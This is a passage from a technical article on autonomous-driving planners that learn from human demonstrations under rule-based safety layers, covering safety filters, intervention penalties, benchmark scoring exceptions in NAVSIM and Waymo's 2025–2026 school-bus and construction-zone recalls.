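The ranges cover different versions of each method. The safety layer eliminated crashes whether or not it was active in training, which supports the containment claim. A collision penalty alone did not eliminate them. Training with the layer made the driving only slightly more human-like, but a four-second drive may be too short to show much difference, since the predicted advantage grows with the length of the drive.

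### Relying on the filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained with a filter in the loop can still reach the best policy that the constraints allow, despite developers' worry that the filter would limit it. But several policies can be equally good while the filter is on. A policy that proposes +0.5 m/s² and is corrected to −0.67 m/s² drives the same as one that proposes −0.67 m/s². The two drive differently only when the filter is missing or wrong.

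Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured that difference on a simulated drone. It had to fly a figure of eight, but the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the task kept pulling it towards the limit, much as a tailgater's style cost does. They trained some controllers without the filter. For the others, they kept the filter on, started every run from a safe position, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The best possible score was 250:

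| Training method | Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 100 | 202 | 202 |

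In the first row, adding the filter to a controller that had never trained with it lowered the score from 222 to 200. The controllers in the third and fourth rows scored well with the filter but could barely follow the figure without it.

With a penalty weight of 10, the average score no longer fell, but the filter was still necessary. Every controller in the study broke the limits when the filter was off, though those trained with heavier penalties did so less often.

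Controllers trained with the filter scored only slightly higher than those trained with a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits. The best scores were 214 and 210, respectively, and individual results varied by about 14 points. On a real drone, where the maximum was 375, the best controller trained with the filter scored 316, one trained with only a penalty scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264. The filter had a clearer advantage during training, where it reduced the share of simulated steps that broke a limit from 83% to 0.2%. That would matter most to a developer who trains on a real vehicle.

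These results come from drones, but a car's planner could learn to rely on its rule layer in the same way. It might keep commanding acceleration behind a lorry and leave all the braking to the rule layer. If the rule underestimated how hard the lorry could brake, the planner would add no margin to compensate. The proofs behind the rule would still hold under their assumptions, and so would containment, but safety would depend even more on the rule's parameter values.

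A style cost learned by inverse reinforcement learning can have a similar weakness. In the three-candidate example, suppose the rule removes the 0.8-second gap during training. The formula then compares only the 1.6- and 2.4-second gaps, which leaves the reward for 0.8 seconds untested. If the drivers mostly chose 1.6 seconds over 2.4, the scorer may extrapolate and score an even shorter gap higher. If an engineer later relaxed the rule, the planner could tailgate, even though the rule had removed every example of tailgating from training.

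### Penalising interventions

A penalty for interventions gives the learner a reason to propose safe actions itself, but its size also affects which safe action the learner prefers. With the same three candidates, suppose the rule layer changes every 0.8-second proposal to 1.6 seconds, so that both proposals earn a style reward of −2. When the learner proposes 1.6 seconds, the car ahead slows in 30% of cases and the rule layer makes a small correction, which doesn't affect the style reward. It never has to correct a proposal of 2.4 seconds. The average rewards are:

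| Proposed gap | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | −2 | −3 | −7 |
| 1.6 s | −2 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| 2.4 s | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Without a penalty, the learner does equally well proposing a gap of 0.8 or 1.6 seconds. With a penalty of 1 it does best proposing 1.6 seconds, and with a penalty of 5 it does best proposing 2.4, with the switch at a penalty of about 3.3. The developer can therefore change the driving style without changing the style cost or the rule. The extra gap may be welcome, but its size depends on the penalty, which is also set by hand. This is consistent with the relocation claim.

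Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on the drone task and a pendulum-balancing task, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. No method with a rule layer broke the safety limits. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward, and adding a constant penalty for interventions improved both replacement and projection.

The effect of the penalty depended on the algorithm. For proximal policy optimization with a list of actions and a fail-safe replacement, the penalty reduced interventions after training from 41% of steps to 1%. For soft actor-critic with random replacement, the rate was 5% with or without the penalty. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty but warn that a learner might exploit it. For example, a car could avoid interventions by staying out of a busy junction.

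Penalties can also make driving smoother. In simulated drone tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, commands changed about half as fast at a penalty weight of 10 as at a weight of 1. In a car, rapid command changes would feel like repeated jerks as the planner repeatedly came up against the rule.

A penalty teaches the learner only what the rule forbids. A low intervention rate after this training shows that the learner has adapted to the rule, including any mistakes in it.

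### Using the rule as a reward

A developer can also use the rule to calculate a reward during training, without correcting any actions. Xu and Alrifaee did this in *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), using control barrier functions for connected vehicles at a simulated four-way junction. In their method, an action that meets the barrier condition gets no penalty. Any other action gets a penalty proportional to how far it falls short, up to a maximum of 1.

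In the 32-metre example, a command of +0.5 m/s² would make h fall by 2.75 m/s when the condition allows only 1 m/s, a shortfall of 1.75 m/s. If the penalty reached its maximum at a shortfall of 3.5 m/s, the penalty for this command would be 0.5. The learner is therefore penalised long before a collision, and the penalty depends on its latest command as well as its distance from the car ahead.

Xu and Alrifaee compared this with two common penalties, one for being close to other vehicles and one for a short time to collision. They scored each policy over 60 seconds, adding 1 for each vehicle that reached its exit, subtracting 1 for each collision and deducting a little for discomfort. They also calculated how strongly a barrier filter would have corrected the commands, without applying the corrections:

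| Safety penalty in training | Average score over all settings | Best score | Correction needed by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward was much less sensitive to its settings, although the averages also depend on which settings the researchers tried. With the best settings, it performed modestly better than time to collision. The simulated vehicles were model-sized, had a top speed of 1 m/s, and shared their positions and speeds, so the results may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

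Xu and Alrifaee did not train a policy with the filter active, so their experiment doesn't show which approach is better. Their reward also turns the safety rule back into a penalty that the learner can trade against progress. Even the best policy issued some commands that a filter would have corrected, so a car trained this way would still need a rule layer on the road.

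## Testing which human habits still get through

Developers have to check the containment claim one habit at a time, because a rule layer that stops tailgating may do nothing about speeding. The check has five steps:

1. List the unsafe habits in the demonstrations. Judge them by a standard that doesn't come from the rule layer, such as traffic law or the advice that new drivers receive.
2. Find the rule that applies to each habit, and the number in that rule.
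3. Predict the result. Either the rule blocks the habit, or no rule covers it, or a rule covers it but the habit stays within the rule's threshold.
4. Run the planner on the same scenes with the rule layer on and off, and compare the driving with the predictions.
5. Repeat the runs with other style costs and other numbers in the rules.

### Habits in the recordings

Developers can find many habits to test for in recordings of ordinary traffic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared recordings from Germany and China with formal versions of traffic rules. German drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. An earlier analysis found far fewer breaches of the safe distance because it left out the driver's reaction time, so developers need to use the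 same standard throughout a test.

They also need to know how common each habit is. In the US recordings that *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* analysed, over half the drivers kept the full safe distance, and most of the others fell only slightly short. Hardly any scored below 0.4 on a scale where 1 is full compliance. A small cluster of scores at the very bottom came from perception errors, mostly overlapping vehicle detections.

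As with DriveIRL's test thresholds, a standard taken from human driving can fail to detect a human habit. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) derived its thresholds for lawful motorway driving from driving habits in a dataset in which most drivers changed lanes with the vehicle behind 14 to 20 metres away. If a developer took 14 metres as the standard, pulling in 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s would count as compliant, although it would leave that car a headway of 0.6 seconds.

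### Matching each habit to a rule

An example rule layer has four rules: the RSS minimum gap with the ego vehicle's braking set at 6 m/s², the RSS sideways gap, the RSS priority rule, and a full stop close to every stop line. It has no speed limit rule.

| Habit in the demonstrations | Rule that applies | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Tailgating: 24 m behind a car at 30 m/s | Minimum gap of 39 m | Blocked |
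| Speeding: 10% above the limit | None | Allowed, because no rule covers it |
| Rolling stop: crossing the line at 2 m/s | Full stop close to the line | Blocked |
| Close passing: 0.5 m from a cyclist | Sideways gap of 0.22 m | Allowed, because it stays within the threshold |
| Late yielding: at 14 m/s, first braking 30 m before a junction | Must be able to stop before entering | Allowed, because it stays within the threshold |

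The minimum gap grows with speed, but it doesn't limit speed on an empty road. The earlier sideways gap of 22 centimetres is for two cars driving straight ahead. Applying it unchanged to cyclists would permit passes that most cyclists would find frightening.

The rule intervenes in late yielding only when the ego vehicle is about 26 metres from the junction, the distance it needs to respond and then brake to a stop at 6 m/s². A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², would start 49 metres away. An ego vehicle that starts braking at 30 metres has to brake at 3.3 m/s² and never triggers the rule. But a driver on the main road can't tell whether it will stop, and may brake hard in response.

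The predictions depend on the details of each rule. If the stop rule included the rolling-stop exception that Tesla later withdrew in a recall, the prediction for the third habit would change from "blocked" to "allowed". The 39-metre rule also allows a driver to follow at 45 metres at 30 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds, which is well short of the two to three seconds that new drivers learn.

### Settling on the limit

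Blocking a habit doesn't return the car to the driving of a careful person. If the style cost is lowest at a gap of 30 metres and rises steadily on either side, a planner that must leave at least 39 metres will leave exactly 39, because every longer gap costs more. The number in the rule has become the car's normal behaviour. In general:

gap = the larger of the learned preference and the rule's minimum

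The table applies this to two style costs and three of the minimum gaps calculated earlier for 30 m/s:

| Gap the style cost prefers | Rule requires 39 m | Rule requires 53 m | Rule requires 79 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 39 m | 53 m | 79 m |
| 60 m | 60 m | 60 m | 79 m |

When the style cost favours a 30-metre gap, every change in the rule changes the car's gap by the same amount, as the relocation claim predicts. When it favours a 60-metre gap, the 39- and 53-metre rules don't constrain the car, so it keeps its learned gap. The two cars drive alike only under the 79-metre rule.

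The fifth step is needed because a developer who tests only one style cost under one rule sees only one cell of this table and can't tell which layer produced the gap. In a real car, the gap will also vary around its limit, since the car ahead keeps changing speed and no controller holds a gap perfectly.

### Risk inside the permitted set

The containment claim is about harm, so a difference between gaps of 39 and 60 metres counts against it only if the shorter gap is more dangerous. The shorter gap is more dangerous only when one of the rule's assumptions fails.

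Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle responds as the formula assumes, but the road is damp and it brakes at only 5 m/s² instead of 6. Gaps of 39, 50 and 60 metres all satisfy the 39-metre rule. From 39 metres back, the ego vehicle hits the other car at about 13 m/s. From 50 metres, it hits at about 7 m/s, and from 60 metres it stops with 5 metres to spare.

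Researchers have measured this kind of risk in distracted drivers. *Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation* models the probability of a rear-end crash from the driver's headway and other factors, using a driving-simulator experiment in which the car ahead braked at 3, 5 or 8 m/s². A developer could run the same kind of test on a planner, with the car ahead braking both less and more sharply than the rule assumes. *A Comparative Study of Accident Risk Related to Speech-Based and Handheld Texting* argues that headway may matter more than speed for rear-end crashes because it combines speed with distance.

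SafetyNet's results fit this pattern, since its fallback layer reduced collisions much more than close calls. But Vitelli and colleagues counted any headway under one second as a close call, no matter which driver caused it, so some of the remaining close calls may have come from other drivers cutting in.

### Measurements with the rules on and off

As with recordings of human drivers, an average can hide the short gaps. If a learned planner would leave 30 metres in 30% of scenes and 60 metres in the rest, its average gap is 51 metres. The 39-metre rule raises that average to only 53.7 metres, although it eliminates every 30-metre gap. In the full distribution, the short gaps disappear and a new cluster forms at 39 metres.

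A useful set of measurements would include:

- **Distributions of headway, time to collision and speed**, with the rule layer on and off. Time to collision alone would miss steady tailgating.
- **Interventions by habit.** A single total could hide frequent interventions for tailgating and none for speeding. A low count for one habit may mean that the planner lacks the habit or that the rule permits it, and the runs with the layer off show which.
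- **The share of time near a limit**, for example within 10% of the minimum gap. In the example above, the ego vehicle would spend about 30% of its time there.

Rolling stops need their own measures, because the usual comparison of a planner's positions with a human driver's may show a gap of only a few metres when the car rolls over the line. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) calls that comparison weakly diagnostic and proposes supplementing it with counts of how often a planner overshoots the line at a red light and how often it stops at a green one. It also measures the error in the planner's speed at the line.

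Tomov and colleagues published one of the few comparisons that keep the learned planner fixed. They ran DriveIRL with and without its safety filter in 717 detailed simulations of 30 seconds each:

| Average per run | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time gap to the car ahead | 1.29 s | 1.31 s |
| Times the gap fell below 1.5 m | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Front collisions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Time above the speed limit | 4.39 s | 2.07 s |

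The shortest gaps barely changed, but the time spent speeding fell by more than half. Going by step 3, we would have expected longer gaps and no change in speeding, because the filter checks only the distance to the road user ahead. Perhaps the faster candidates failed this check more often. If so, the filter reduced speeding only as a side effect and would not reduce it on an empty road.

The gap result is weaker evidence against containment than it looks. The team picked these scenes because they were hard, the other vehicles replayed recorded movements without reacting, and the shortest gap in a run reflects only its worst moment, which another driver may have caused. In the 134 simulated cut-ins described earlier, the filter raised the shortest projected time to collision from 0.67 to 1.02 seconds. Gap distributions from ordinary car-following would show whether the filter changes the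 gap in everyday driving.

### Habits that learned planners picked up

In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Musk said no line of code made the car stop at a stop sign, because the system learned from videos recorded by Tesla cars. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported that the car slowed at one stop sign and drove over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of human drivers in Tesla's data came to a complete stop.

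According to Musk, Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The system still made a rolling stop on this drive, a year and a half after Tesla had removed the written rule allowing them. A single drive can't show how often this happened, but the system probably learned it from the driving data.

A fault is easier to trace when the demonstrator's behaviour is known. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate a scripted driver in a simulator. They then checked its predicted actions against three parts of the UK Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users.

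The imitator passed 92.9% of all checks, but it kept to a safe speed on icy roads only 43.6% of the time. Dagda and colleagues point out that the demonstrations themselves did not always comply with the rules. The imitator never slowed as required when a pedestrian had priority. This complete failure is not visible in the overall pass rate, which is a strong reason to report each habit separately.

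They then trained the planner further, with a reward for obeying the rules and a penalty for departing from the demonstrator. With the best of three training methods, the planner complied fully on icy roads and when giving way. Its score for following distance rose only from 0.75 to about 0.80, on a scale from −1 (always violates) to 1 (always complies). They attribute the small gain to the difficulty of adjusting continuously to other vehicles. The penalty for departing from the demonstrator may also have limited it. They tested short projections of each action, so the results don't show how the planner would drive over a whole journey.

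A planner can develop bad habits that don't come from human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tested a policy that had no reward for yielding at stop lines. In 63 scenes with one vehicle on a main road and another behind a stop line, hiding the line changed which vehicle yielded only once, so there was no sign that the policy used the line. In one set of pedestrian tests, the policy stopped to let the pedestrian cross in 39% of cases. If a planner trained on human driving also yields late, a developer should compare it with a self-play planner before attributing the habit to the human data.

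Interactive rules are hard even after targeted training. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) measures how often a planner both obeys a traffic sign and reaches its destination. Standard planners did both only 2.9 to 9.0% of the time. One planner with rule-specific training obeyed the sign in 96.6% of 5,800 runs, but its compliance at crosswalks and roundabouts was only about 81%. In almost a quarter of all runs, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination, a failure that a test counting only violations would have missed.

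### The NAVSIM exception

A benchmark can hide an inherited habit if it uses the human driver to decide which faults count. NAVSIM version 2, a widely used benchmark, does this in its scoring. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it gives a planner recorded camera images, simulates the four-second trajectory that the planner proposes, and computes:

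score = product of four penalty terms × weighted average of five other measures

The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The average gives time to collision and progress a weight of 5 each, and lane keeping and two comfort measures a weight of 2 each. A planner that fails only lane keeping therefore scores 14/16, or 87.5%, and one that runs a red light scores zero.

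Under the exception, the scorer ignores a breach if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. Cao and colleagues introduced it because some apparent breaches are labelling errors and others are sensible driving, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Without it, a planner could lose points for copying a good decision.

A planner that has learned a bad habit is most likely to repeat it in scenes where the human driver did the same. If the human ran a red light, the exception lets a planner that also runs it score 100% instead of zero, so stopping gains a planner nothing on that measure. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exception could overlook important failures, since human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety".

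Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured how often the exception applies. They studied GTRS-Dense, a planner that learns to score 16,384 candidate trajectories per scene and whose training labels use the same exception. If the human fails a check, the label generator marks every candidate as passing it. This happened in 12,576 of 103,288 training scenes, or 12.2%:

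| Check that the human failed | Scenes | Candidates that had failed it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 16,380 |
| Direction of travel | 876 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 16,384 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 16,384 |

In about half of the traffic-light scenes, every candidate failed. That suggests a fault in the scene or its labels more than a driver who ran a light, and supports the case for an exception. In nearly all the lane-keeping scenes, some candidates passed, so the exception erased a real difference between candidates. The counts don't show which drivers moved over for an obstacle and which cut a corner.

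The low count for time to collision is partly due to how the scenes were selected. NAVSIM's developers had already removed scenes in which the human driver did badly on an earlier score, which covered collisions and time to collision but not lane keeping or traffic lights.

The exception affects what a planner learns as well as how it is scored. In a typical test scene with the lane-keeping exception, GTRS-Dense ranked a candidate that kept its lane above one that didn't 71% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 98% in similar scenes without the exception. Guo and colleagues then briefly continued the training with the original labels restored. In scenes where the human had failed a check, this improved lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points compared with the same extra training on the published labels, but made successive plans less consistent. There was no clear difference in the overall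 score.

In an extreme case, the exception rewarded a planner that ignored all other road users. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that this planner, which just drove straight ahead, scored 79.6, while a replay of the human driver scored 74.0. With some software versions, a numerical fault sent the simulated cars, including the human's, kilometres off the road. The human therefore failed several checks in almost every scene, and the exception removed those checks from every planner's score.

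When Wei and colleagues calculated the motion differently, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. On a smaller set of scenes, repairing the fault but leaving the exception on put the blind planner last again. The fault triggered the false result, and the exception turned a shared failure into high scores. Wei and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report how often such exceptions apply and include blind planners as a check.

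Developers who use NAVSIM to look for inherited habits should also score the planner without the exception, then review the scenes where the two scores differ. This would still miss several habits in the earlier table, because none of the nine measures covers speed limits, stop signs or headway. A planner could speed, roll through stop signs and follow too closely at a steady speed without lowering its score.

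## Finding the failures of the rules themselves

Tests for inherited habits take the rules as given and measure how the learned planner drives under them. To test the relocation claim, developers have to allow that the rules themselves can be wrong. They need an independent measure of harm, such as crashes, near misses and breaches of traffic law, and a way to trace each harmful event to its source.

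One way is to replay the event in a simulator and change one part at a time:

1. Replace the sensed positions of other road users with their true positions. If the harm disappears, the rule layer was acting on a false picture of the road.
2. Add a rule for the hazard. If the harm disappears, the rule was missing.
3. Switch off each rule that was active. If the harm disappears, a rule intervened when it shouldn't have, or conflicted with another rule.
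4. Replace the style cost with one learned from more careful drivers.

Several of these changes may prevent the same crash. For example, if a planner speeds because it learned to and no rule forbids it, either a new rule or a new style cost will stop the speeding. The best evidence that a failure has moved to the rules or their inputs is harm that persists under every reasonable style cost and disappears only when the rules or inputs change.

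### Missing rules

The four-rule layer used to test for inherited habits covers following distance, sideways distance, priority and stop lines, but has no rule for school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. An ego vehicle coming the other way meets no stop line, has no vehicle in its lane and has plenty of room to the side, so it can drive past the bus without an intervention, even when a child is about to cross.

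The learned planner may not fill this gap. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes one such stop in Austin, where a driverless Waymo car and five passenger vehicles passed a bus while it was picking up children. A planner trained on recordings of those five vehicles would learn to pass the bus.

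A log of interventions can't reveal a missing rule, because it records only interventions by existing rules. Developers have to use outside sources, going through the traffic code section by section and reading crash reports and complaints. Cameras on that school bus, for example, recorded the vehicles that passed it regardless of how the vehicles' own software interpreted the scene.

A rule can also exist but require too little. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In those cases the cars had detected the hazard, so the fault was in their response, but that doesn't show whether the response came from a written rule or a learned preference.

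### False alarms

A rule layer that brakes for a nonexistent hazard endangers the driver behind. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s with a tailgater 24 metres behind it, and the rule layer brakes at 6 m/s² for a shadow. The tailgater brakes equally hard, but 1.5 seconds later. Each second of false braking slows the ego vehicle by 6 m/s and, because of the tailgater's delay, eventually shortens the gap by 9 metres. One second leaves a gap of 15 metres, and after about 2.7 seconds the tailgater can no longer avoid a crash. If the ego vehicle keeps braking, the tailgater hits it at a closing speed of 9 m/s.

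In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard and was hit from behind. Three crashes are too few to estimate a rate, and hard braking is sometimes the right response.

When a false alarm leads to a rear-end crash, RSS holds the driver behind responsible for following too closely. A developer who counts only at-fault collisions would therefore miss the crash. Tests of the rule layer should count every crash that wouldn't have happened without its intervention. They also need simulated traffic that reacts to the automated vehicle and follows it at realistic distances.

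False alarms are hard to eliminate because the rule layer makes so many checks. If it made ten checks a second and one in a million gave a false alarm, a car would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 1,080 times a day.

Engineers can require three detections in a row before the car brakes. This removes many brief errors, but a shadow or an overhead sign may cause a false detection that lasts longer. The requirement also delays every genuine response by 0.2 seconds. With ego braking of 6 m/s², the minimum gap in the motorway example rises from 39 metres to 47. If the engineers forget to increase the gap, the car will have fewer false alarms but miss more hazards.

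### Conflicts and ranked rules

Two sensible rules can together forbid everything. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when a load falls off a trailer 22 metres ahead and blocks the right half of the lane. The line on the left is solid, and the lane beyond it is empty. The car has three candidate trajectories:

| Candidate | Speed at which it hits the load | Distance over the solid line |
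|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² in the lane | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Move left by 1.2 m | No collision | 0.35 m |
| Move left by 1.6 m | No collision | 0.75 m |

Suppose a vehicle is too close to a load in its lane to stop in time, and can avoid it only by crossing a solid line. If "don't hit anything" and "don't cross a solid line" are both absolute, the planner has no permitted option. If its fallback is an emergency stop, the vehicle will hit the load, even though it could have crossed the line safely.

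A rulebook solves this by ranking the rules. The planner compares the candidates on the highest rule first and keeps the ones that break it least. It uses the next rule only to choose among those, and continues down the list. Here the planner eliminates braking in the lane under the collision rule, then picks the 1.2-metre move over the longer one under the solid-line rule. If several candidates were still tied, it would use the style cost to choose between them.

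With a strict ranking of rules, engineers don't have to decide how many centimetres of solid line are worth 1 m/s of impact speed, as they would with a weighted sum. But a strict ranking can give absurd results when the highest rule measures a small risk. The planner would cross the line whenever doing so cut the estimated chance of a collision from 0.0011% to 0.0010%. Engineers therefore also have to set a tolerance by hand, so that the planner treats two risks as equal when they differ by less than that amount.

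A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked when neither law nor custom settles which matters more. If one trajectory does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the planner needs another way to choose between them.

Conflicts are more likely when a rule requires the car to move, for example to get out of another vehicle's way, than when it only requires the car to hold back, as the basic RSS responses do.

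### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus switched off its signals. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In some encounters, the software classified the waiting car as a possible obstruction to the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the way.

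Those features had been in the cars for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and this change brought two requirements into conflict. Testing either requirement alone might have missed the conflict.

The repaired software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In a rulebook, this fix would mean reordering two rules. But Waymo didn't say whether the two priorities were written rules, terms in a cost function or learned preferences, so the recall isn't evidence for or against the relocation claim. Waymo also didn't mention habits copied from human drivers in its explanation.

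The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company decided on 30 October to send out a fix. The last car received it on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout was only beginning on that date, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. That can't explain what happened in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents came after the company had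 reported the fix complete. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes.

### A false picture of the road

The cause of one of the 2026 incidents is partly known. In the Austin case of 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the company's driverless cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish what the car's own sensors had detected.

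A correct rule gives the wrong result when its input is false. For example, "Stay stopped while the signals are active" permits a car to go if the software has wrongly recorded the signals as inactive. In most designs, the learned planner and the rule layer use the same description of the scene, so a single error in it causes both to go wrong.

Suppose the minimum gap is 39 metres at 30 m/s and the sensing software places the car ahead 10 metres too far away. A style cost learned from a tailgater brings the ego vehicle to a measured gap of 39 metres. The rule layer accepts this, but the true gap is 29 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle will hit it at about 11 m/s, even if it responds exactly as the rule assumes. A better rule using the same measurement could not have prevented this. If the software misses an object completely, the planner cannot apply any rule to it.

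Independent sensing gives the rule layer its own view of the road, for example from radar when the planner relies mainly on cameras. Suppose the main system misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 encounters and the second system misses one in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both systems fail together once in 10 million encounters. But both may fail in heavy rain, or when they meet a type of object that neither development team included in its data. If the second system misses a tenth of the objects that the first one misses, they fail together 100 times as often, or once in 100,000 encounters. Developers therefore have to measure how often the systems fail together, because they can't calculate it from the two separate miss rates alone.

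A second system also adds false alarms if either one can make the car brake. If the car brakes only when both systems detect a hazard, false alarms become rarer, but the car misses every hazard that either system misses.

Uncertainty margins are a simpler protection against small errors. If the measured distance could be wrong by 3 metres and the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s, the rule can use the worse value of each. The distance error adds 3 metres to the minimum gap, and the speed error adds 3.7 metres because a car at 29 m/s stops in less distance than one at 30 m/s. The minimum gap would then be about 46 metres instead of 39. This works only for objects that the software has detected. To guard against missed objects, the rule has to require positive evidence that the road is clear and treat any unconfirmed area as occupied, which causes more unnecessary braking.

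An object that disappears from view needs different treatment. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A rule that uses only the current image would stop applying at that moment, while a rule with memory, like the stop-sign shield, could keep the last command in force. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software failed in this way. The company completed an update on 6 November 2026.

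### The California freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

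Similar events had led to a recall earlier in the year, and Waymo partly explained them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

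These are different failures. If a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, its priorities were wrong. If it didn't recognise the zone, it had misread the road, and no ranking of rules would have helped. With the wording "and/or", it is unclear how many cars failed in each way, though Waymo did report that the cars in the Phoenix events failed to recognise the signs.

As a remedy, Waymo improved its software's recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. It also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures earlier and give more remote help to cars that had entered one. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

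Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and by late November it was still working on a permanent remedy. In its public statement, Waymo attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, but did not explain why the car does this.

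The November cars may have had the same fault as those in May, a fault introduced by the June update, or an unrelated one. Waymo could find out by replaying its recordings with the closure marked correctly in the scene description. The problem was recognition if the simulated car then stayed out of the closure, and the planner if it still went in. In the second case, replays that changed the rules and costs one at a time could show which part of the planner was at fault.

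### Measuring the rule layer

A count of interventions shows how often the rule layer acted, but not whether it was right to act. Developers also need to know, for each scene, whether an intervention was needed. They can find out by simulating the scene without the rule layer and checking for harm. Suppose they do this for 10,000 scenes:

| | Intervention needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer intervened | 95 | 198 |
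| Rule layer did not intervene | 5 | 9,702 |

The rule layer missed 5% of the scenes that needed it and intervened in only 2% of the others. Because dangerous scenes are rare, 198 of its 293 interventions, about two-thirds, were still unnecessary. The results should include both error rates and the harm that followed each type of error, since an unnecessary intervention that causes only some discomfort on an empty road can cause a crash when another car is tailgating.

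Some interventions will look unnecessary because the worst case the rule guards against didn't happen in that scene. If the car ahead never braked, a 15-metre gap did no harm. Developers should repeat each scene with the other road users moving in several plausible ways, including braking hard.

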